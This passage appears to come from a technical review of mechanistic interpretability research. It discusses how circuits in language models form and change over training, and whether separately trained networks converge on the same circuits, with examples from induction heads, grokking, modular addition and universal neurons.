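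*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a disagreement of this sort. It followed a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model through ten epochs (passes through the data) of extra training on text much like its original training data. Later circuits' overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept declining. Yet the original circuit performed best in the last epochs, measured by how often the right token was among its ten most probable. The circuit may have improved partly because the whole model had learned more facts, since the measure isn't relative to the full model's performance. Still, the original edges clearly still worked after the search stopped selecting them.

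A drop in overlap also needs a baseline, which here is the overlap between two searches at the same checkpoint.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

The best-known case of a circuit forming is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two tests on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next, so a one-layer model can't form this circuit.

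Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the loss (prediction error) on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. They analysed 34 transformers throughout training and found that those with more than one layer acquired most of this ability during a short period early on, when a bump appears in the training loss. Induction heads formed in the same period.

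Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, the improvement shifted too. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and the researchers say their case that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning is preliminary.

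One explanation for the suddenness is that the parts are useless separately. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, use a toy model in which a circuit's output is a product of its parts. With three parts and a single number for each, the loss would be

$$L = (1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2bc\,(1 - abc).$$

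The second expression gives how strongly training pushes $a$ to grow. It is about 0.02 when all three parts are at 0.1, and about 0.44, or 22 times as strong, when all three are at 0.5. Each part therefore grows slowly until the others are partly in place, and then they all grow quickly. A circuit that seems to appear suddenly may have been forming slowly before then.

A model can also learn a simpler solution first. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each token's probability depends on the previous token. The models first based their predictions on how often each token had occurred in the sequence. Later they switched rapidly to using which token tends to follow which, as an induction head can. The paper found evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one.

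### Measuring a circuit before it shows in behaviour

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest until about the 10,000th epoch, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking.

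The finished network represents numbers as waves of five "key" frequencies. Ablating these reduced its performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to construct two measures for earlier checkpoints:

- *restricted loss*, the loss when only the key frequencies remain
- *excluded loss*, the loss when they ablate the key frequencies and keep everything else

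Both changed steadily before the jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues infer that the network first memorised the training pairs and then gradually built the general circuit alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorisation. Accuracy jumped in this last stage, after the general circuit had formed.

In terms of the four locations, the circuit's internal steps became regular before its outcome did, because the memorised answers still interfered with the outcome. A researcher who judged by accuracy on new pairs would therefore have concluded that the circuit formed later than it did.

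Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures show when the final circuit grew, but they could miss a different circuit that worked temporarily and then disappeared. To find such a circuit, researchers would have to search the earlier checkpoints too.

### New heads for the same steps

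In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were the "Mary" task, completing a date range, verb agreement, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the full model's performance.

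Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion. Performance on the tasks that need them rose at about the same time. After that, performance was mostly steady, but individual heads still changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 became better at it.

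These changes probably aren't noise from the search. The result of the test for name movers, for example, depends mainly on the weights.

To find out whether the steps of the "Mary" circuit also changed, Tigges and colleagues classified the heads afresh at each checkpoint and calculated, for each step,

$$\frac{\sum_{h \in T} |e_h|}{\sum_{h} |e_h|}.$$

Here $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ on that step, and $T$ is the set of heads of the expected type. For the last step, $T$ consists of the name movers and the copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of names that have already appeared. Their share was above 70%, and the shares for earlier steps were generally above 50%. In the five models tested, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly level after the circuit formed.

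This is good evidence for the last step, but weaker evidence for the first. A head counted as detecting the repetition if its score for induction or duplicate tokens was above average, and many heads could meet that standard while detecting little repetition. Other routes may also exist despite the high shares, since heads of unexpected types could account for up to half of the effect on an earlier step.

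The overlap measures are harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues calculated the Jaccard index between the nodes of each circuit and those of earlier ones, then smoothed the results by giving the newest value a weight of one half. Larger models had higher and steadier overlap, although the pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably late in training. Smoothing makes brief changes look smaller, since a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 at one checkpoint would appear as a drop to 0.6. Without smoothing, the overlap with the final circuit rose gradually but fluctuated between checkpoints. Some of that fluctuation may be estimation variance.

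In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. The models had to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of pairs of singular and plural sentences at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, and on 94.8% at the end of training, after 143,000 steps.

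At first, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was plural. By step 18,000, head L13 H7 had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

Neurons in the MLP layers were more stable. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by importance and estimated how many of the top neurons it takes to pass two tests. In the first, ablating the neurons must remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In the second, replacing their activations with those from the matching sentence must move the preference at least halfway to that sentence's verb. At step 18,000, 21 neurons were enough. All 21 were in the larger set at step 8,000, 20 were in the set at step 50,000, and 18 were in the set at the end of training.

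However, the neurons changed which head they sent information through. Early in training, they mostly used L15 H7. In the middle, some used both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most used L13 H7. Seeing that the circuit was partly kept and partly rerouted requires tracking both the heads and the neurons.

The new route may not be quite equivalent to the old one. At the end of training, Pythia-1B's errors were on sentences where another noun differs in number from the subject. It made fewer errors at step 2,000. Yao and colleagues call this somewhat mysterious, and they don't show that the change of heads caused it.

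### In-context learning that fades

Sometimes training replaces the procedure as well. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that the models could predict from either context or memory. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as the models came to rely on memory, while the training loss continued to fall. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* studies the same fading with a different kind of artificial data.

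The 2025 paper on "coopetition" investigates the cause using a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP. The network receives two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character whose label it must predict. The third belongs to the same class as one of the first two, so the network can copy the label from the context. Each class also keeps its label throughout training, so the network can memorise the label instead.

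To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers swap labels in the context. If training always paired character X with label 24 and Y with 25, they show X with 25 and Y with 24, then test which label the network gives X. An output of 25 means the network is using the context, and 24 means it is using memory. Early in training the network output 25, and by the end it output 24. However, it hardly ever output a memorized label that was absent from the context, so it had learned to select the memorized label from those in the context.

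To find which layer caused the switch, Singh and colleagues mixed weights from different checkpoints. They put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, and these behaved almost as before, provided that the second layer's heads had already formed. When they combined the first layer from one checkpoint with the rest of the network from later ones, the behaviour hardly changed from that point on. So the first layer caused the switch. Its heads had attended to the previous token, as induction requires, but later attended to the current token instead. The second-layer induction heads remained and became part of the memory strategy.

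Comparing circuits by membership could easily miss this change, because the same heads matter before and after. Testing a fixed circuit for faithfulness could miss it too, because the circuit would run with the new weights and might match the new model just as well. Swapping the labels reveals the change because the two strategies then give different answers.

In-context learning appears before memory replaces it because the two strategies share heads. A new network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the finished second layer from the original run, even though that layer had ended up serving memory. The two strategies compete for the first layer, but developing either one helps form the second layer that both use.

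Their full toy model has both effects:

$$\big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a \otimes d\|^2.$$

The vectors $a$ and $d$ stand for the first layer's two possible roles, in-context learning and memory, while $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and stars mark the ideal values. Because $\mu$ is positive, only memory can bring the loss to zero. The last term penalises using the first layer for both roles. Singh and colleagues made $d$ much longer than $a$ so that memory takes longer to learn. In simulations, $a$ grows first, then shrinks to zero as $d$ grows and replaces it.

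If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning should last because memory has no final advantage. Singh and colleagues tried to create this condition in a real network by making the matching character in the context identical to the one in the question, and so easier to find. In-context learning then lasted, which supports the explanation. However, all these experiments used artificial data, so they don't show how often large language models replace one strategy with another.

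Memorisation can also replace a general circuit after grokking. Barez and colleagues describe an account in which memorising and general circuits compete because they differ in efficiency under weight decay. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on a smaller dataset.

### Fine-tuning and late training

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. It could strengthen an existing circuit, which would raise performance without changing many edges, or it could build a different one.

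There is evidence that circuits stay in place during fine-tuning, and also evidence that they change. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash and colleagues, 2024), a study of entity tracking in 7-billion-parameter models cited by Tigges and colleagues, concludes that fine-tuning improves mechanisms the model already has. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning mainly added and removed edges in the middle layers. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed.

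The second result depends partly on how the paper selects edges. It keeps those that score above the 95th percentile, so if the number of candidate edges is the same before and after fine-tuning, every edge that enters the circuit must replace another. An edge could therefore leave the circuit even if its effect stayed the same or grew. Reporting each edge's score before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish rewiring from some edges strengthening more than others.

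Fine-tuning probably strengthens a circuit when the model can already do the task fairly well, and has to build more when it can't. To test this, researchers could adapt the weight mixing in the 2025 coopetition paper by putting the fine-tuned weights for the original circuit into the original model and leaving everything else unchanged. If most of the improvement appears, fine-tuning has probably strengthened that circuit.

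Even a short final stage of ordinary training can greatly change how much a model's performance depends on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens and then through two alternative final stages of about 51 billion tokens each, with selected data and a falling learning rate. At each checkpoint, the circuit for the "Mary" task was built from components that were important on at least 95% of prompts. The circuit's necessity, meaning how much performance depends on it, was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. It was 9–13% after the final stages, each of which added little more than 1% to the training.

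The model might have moved the task to other components, or it might have begun to use different components for different prompts. The second possibility fits the finding that the important components overlapped less across prompts after the final stages. In that case, fewer components would be shared across prompts, and ablating the shared ones would do less damage. On a multiple-choice task about colours, the same final stages increased this overlap, and accuracy rose from 38% to 98%. The same extra training can therefore make a circuit more regular across inputs on one task and less regular on another.

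Features are also hard to compare across checkpoints, because SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint may divide the same activations differently. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains one dictionary on several checkpoints together, so that each feature has a counterpart in all of them. It then calculates each checkpoint's share of a feature's effect on a task. In Pythia-1B, a feature for singular nouns such as "woman" had 55% of its effect at the checkpoint after 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. Its importance apparently fell and then rose again, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would miss. However, these shares don't show whether the feature ever had a large effect.

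### When is it still the same circuit?

Suppose training eventually replaces every head in the "Mary" circuit, but the heads at each checkpoint still carry out the same three steps. If a circuit is a subgraph, the original circuit is gone, because a subgraph consists of particular nodes and edges, but if a circuit is a type of process defined by its steps, it has persisted. The same two answers follow from Krickel's distinction between a machine-like structure and a sequence of causes.

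The cases from training differ in what they preserve.

| Case | Parts | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" task, Pythia-160M | Some heads lose their function and others take over | Mostly the same |
| Verb agreement, Pythia-1B | Most subject neurons stay, the main head changes | The same in outline |
| Labelling characters, two-layer transformer | Second-layer heads stay, first-layer heads change function | Different |

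*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) found that the top-ranked heads changed while a circuit formed, and it identifies the circuit by the relation between roles instead of by particular heads. This criterion is sensible for explaining how a model does a task. But it allows circuits in two separately trained networks to be the same circuit in the same sense as circuits at two checkpoints of one network. Persistence then means that the same type of circuit recurs.

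For one particular circuit to have lasted through training, there must also be some continuity in its parts, though not all of them need to survive. If training replaced a random 1% of a large circuit's parts from each checkpoint to the next, the circuit at each checkpoint would be almost identical to the one before. But after 142 intervals, about the number between Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints, only 24% of the original parts would remain. Pythia-1B's agreement circuit has this continuity, because many of its neurons stayed during the move from one head to another.

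Training changes a head's weights, so head 4.6 before and after 30 billion tokens of training is the same head only in its position in the network. If an engineer had suppressed the name movers by disabling the head at that position, her intervention would stop working, even though the model still found the right name by the same steps.

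## Do separately trained networks learn the same circuit?

A researcher can follow head 4.6 from one checkpoint of a network to another because both come from the same training run. If two networks start from different random weights, head 4.6 in one has no particular connection with head 4.6 in the other, and reordering the heads within a layer wouldn't change what either network computes.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. They presented it as speculation, based partly on curve detectors that appear in the early layers of many image models.

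Separately trained networks learn the same circuit in a weak sense if they develop the same kinds of components, as many language models develop induction heads. They do so in a strong sense if they also learn the same algorithm. Researchers don't use these labels consistently. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) count a shared algorithm as weak universality and reserve "strong" for networks that share particular features and circuits. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) instead distinguish four things that networks might share: outputs, computational steps, represented information and specialised components.

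### Adding numbers on a clock face

Modular addition is a good test case because the networks are small enough to analyze in detail. A network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. Clock arithmetic uses $n=12$, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied for grokking uses angles. For each frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/n$. The algorithm has three steps:

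1. Represent $a$ as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle, and $b$ in the same way.
2. Multiply coordinates to add the angles, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$ and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is right.

With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. If $n$ is 59, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.994. But the highest-scoring wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the logits from several frequencies widens the gap.

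Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza. It averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Each answer gets two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, and the network uses absolute values to treat both sides alike. The logits are then roughly

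$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors depended on $a-b$. With six circles, the network was right on every pair, because the other circles make up for each circle's predictable errors.

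### Same data, different algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was held constant, and found that the two differed in gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance. Gradient symmetry measures how similarly the logits respond to small changes in $a$'s vector and in $b$'s. It should be high if the network averages the two vectors. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's logit depends mainly on $a-b$, as it does in the Pizza.

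| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

*The Clock and the Pizza* also reports results for many networks trained with attention partway between constant and standard. As attention became more standard, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks the change came closer to standard attention. Some networks may mix the two, using the Clock on some frequencies and the Pizza on others. All the networks were trained on the same task, so the settings alone seemed to determine the algorithm.

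These two algorithms don't cover all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have used imperfect circles. But some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for future work.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

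Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. They looked at what the first layer of MLP neurons receives. Each neuron's input is close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi'),$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are shifts that the neuron has learned. This is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. A Clock should already have calculated $\cos w(a+b)$ by this point, and no such sum can equal that. If the two shifts are the same, the neurons that share a frequency together represent the midpoint, as in the Pizza.

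The shifts were nearly always close to equal with either kind of attention. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had described as a Clock, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in one such group of neurons, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared which inputs activated neurons most strongly across hundreds of training runs. The distributions for constant and standard attention were about 0.02 apart, and each was about 0.1 from the distribution for networks with no attention layer.

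This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have much the same first layer. Zhong and colleagues measured gradients and final logits, and the gap they found between 99% and 33% still shows that the networks differ. But that gap is now weaker evidence that one network multiplies and the other averages.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the variants as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, the number is 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

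The networks do something similar but less exact. The neurons for one frequency respond to a band of candidate answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set of candidates, and only the right answer scores well on every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The number of frequencies that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs learned did grow this slowly. The exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learns all the available frequencies (29 when $n$ is 59). Earlier studies of networks with trainable embeddings had found between three and seven frequencies.

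McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The algorithm is still specific enough to exclude a memorised table of sums and to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn. It doesn't specify how the network combines $a$ and $b$, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Two networks could therefore share the abstract algorithm and still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described.

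### Other groups and other levels

Chughtai and colleagues studied a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. Each task uses a mathematical group, which is a set of operations in which doing one and then another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group. The network receives operations $a$ and $b$ and must output the combined operation $ab$.

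Their proposed algorithm assigns each operation a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate $c$ the logit

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the entries on the diagonal. The result is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the logit is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the Clock is a special case.

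Chughtai and colleagues concluded that this algorithm fitted networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each. The networks were much less consistent in which representations they learned. In 50 training runs on rearrangements of five items, networks most often learned two representations, usually the same pair, with one and four dimensions. Some learned more representations or different ones, but none learned the six-dimensional one. The order also varied, though networks tended to learn simpler representations first.

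Even the shared algorithm is in dispute. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) found a different algorithm in networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions. It is based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide a group. The bands of candidates in modular addition are a looser version of cosets, so McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. They haven't tested the groups between these two cases.

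For modular addition, the evidence for universality depends on how closely we describe the network.

| Description | Do separately trained networks share it? |
|---|---|
| Gives the right remainder | Yes, if training succeeds |
| Combines several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer | Yes, in nearly all the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Multiplies coordinates or averages points | Disputed |
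| Uses particular frequencies | No, they vary with the random seed |
| Uses particular neurons | No, the numbering is arbitrary |

More abstract descriptions are easier to satisfy, but they support fewer predictions about a new network. Suppose a researcher finds that ablating frequency 17 ruins one network's answers. She can expect another network to depend on a few frequencies, but she has no reason to expect 17 to be among them. Calling the networks "the same" is harmless if she says which description she means, but it leads to unsupported predictions if she establishes only the abstract description and then relies on the detailed one.

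### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Language models are too large for anyone to write down their whole algorithm, so researchers mostly compare parts. Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons in five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens.

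Some correlation between neurons arises without any real match, because a layer has thousands of neurons to choose from. As a baseline, they mixed the neurons of each layer at random and looked for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's score, its excess correlation, is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of another model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with a random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 passes if its baseline is 0.2 but fails if its baseline is 0.4.

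In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. If one of these neurons had a close match in one of the other models, it usually had one in the rest. Most had a clear meaning. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. Some had a recognisable effect instead, such as making the model less certain of the next token.

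These percentages are a poor estimate of how much the models have in common. Gurnee and colleagues admit that no threshold is principled, and theirs is strict. The test also only matches single neurons with single neurons. If one model has a neuron for medical text and another spreads that feature over three neurons that also respond to other things, the test will miss the shared feature. The result is strong evidence that GPT-2 models don't learn the same neurons, but much weaker evidence about whether they learn the same features.

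The neurons that recur across models seem to matter for prediction. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) also compared five GPT-2 models and found that ablating these universal neurons made predictions significantly worse. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training were still universal at later stages.

Separately trained networks can share a large-scale pattern but differ in its details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) trained four copies of a small model from different seeds and mapped tokens using a measure calculated from the attention heads. The overall shape of the map was very similar in all four copies, but one part, which the paper calls the spacing fin, developed one way in two copies and another way in the other two.

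### Comparing parts that have no shared names

Matching features across networks is harder than matching neurons. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that two models' SAE dictionaries have no built-in correspondence. For example, feature 6510 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 6510 in another.

One solution is to match units by their behaviour on the same text, as Gurnee and colleagues did. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) does this for attention heads in models trained from different seeds. It compares the heads' attention matrices, which record how strongly each token attends to the others. Because the rows and columns stand for tokens, two heads' matrices are directly comparable even if the models' internal vectors are unrelated.

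Researchers can also match heads by function. They write a test for the function, such as Olsson and colleagues' tests for induction heads, and apply it to every head in both networks. This works across different architectures, and the function can be in a different place in each network. However, researchers find only the functions they thought to test for, and two heads that pass the same test may differ in everything else they do.

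Both approaches compare parts, so neither shows that two networks combine those parts in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether networks do this without describing the algorithm. They use "interpretation" to mean an algorithmic description of how a network does a task, and they define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

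Nobody can list every such network, so they generate a sample. If a component plays no part in the circuit for a task, changing it should produce a new network with the same interpretation. To compare networks 1 and 2, their procedure does the following:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit.
2. Measure the distance between two networks by how poorly a linear map predicts one's activations from the other's, in both directions.
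3. Check whether a version of network 1 is at least as close to another version of itself as to a version of network 2. Do the same starting from network 2.
4. Repeat many times, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of trials in which each network was closer to its own kind.

The score, which they call congruity, is

$$1 - |q_1 + q_2 - 1|.$$

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant's origin should make no difference. Each network should then be closer to its own variants in about half of the trials, which gives a score of about 1. If each network is closer to its own variants in 95% of trials, the score is 0.1.

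The formula is flawed because it adds the two shares before comparing them with 1. Suppose network 1's variants are very similar to each other and network 2's are widely scattered. Network 1 might always be closer to its own variants than to network 2's, and network 2 might never be closer to its own. Then $q_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = 0$, which gives a perfect score of 1 even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting $q_1$ and $q_2$ separately would reveal the difference.

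Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They built six transformers by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two used counting. They made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution, averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. It therefore seems to measure how similar two algorithms are as well as whether they match.

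Sun and Toneva then turned to the "Mary" task. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that researchers could study Pythia-160M's method for this task and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, which is about 17 times as large. Two pairings of a Pythia model with a GPT-2 model had unexpectedly high congruity, for which Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation.

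These results fit the earlier findings, but they don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, and either difference could make activations more alike within a family. Networks trained on modular addition with different kinds of attention would be a better test, since they share their data and most of their design. The method also doesn't require interpreting the circuit, but it does require finding which components lie outside it, so any errors in the circuit affect the variants.

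Sun and Toneva also prove a limit on how similar two interpretations can be when the networks' activations differ. If $\varepsilon$ is the allowed distance between the two sets of implementations, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\mathrm{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip} + 1}.$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ is the distance between the networks' activations, and $\Delta$ is an upper bound on how much their outputs differ. The terms $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ allow for activations that don't relate linearly to the output, and $\mathrm{Lip}$ is the largest factor by which the activations can magnify a small change in the circuit. A large enough difference in activations therefore implies different interpretations.

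Similar activations are less conclusive, because the matching upper limit on the distance between interpretations grows with how much each one's implementations can vary. An abstract interpretation, such as McCracken and colleagues' algorithm for modular addition, can be implemented in very different ways, so similar activations guarantee little about whether two networks share it.

### Recurrence across networks and reliability within one

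A circuit that appears in only one network can still work on every input to that network. If one training run in a thousand produced an unusual way of adding numbers, that circuit could give the right answer to every sum. A circuit can also recur across networks without doing the same thing on every input. Successor heads recur across model families, but the one that Gould and colleagues examined on ordinary text often did something other than continue a list.

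Testing ten thousand prompts on one network doesn't show how often other training runs would produce the same circuit. If a circuit appears in five out of five training runs, we can be 95% confident only that it appears in at least 55% of such runs, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. One representation never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs, so it probably occurs in fewer than about 6% of runs with the same settings. Neither calculation covers networks trained with different settings, which Zhong and colleagues found could matter more than the seed.

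Whether recurrence matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain. An engineer who monitors one deployed model can rely on a circuit that no other model has, as long as it keeps working in that model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* gives an example where recurrence does matter, a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers who want to learn about the disease from the model's circuits first need to check that the circuits recur when they retrain the model from other starting weights.
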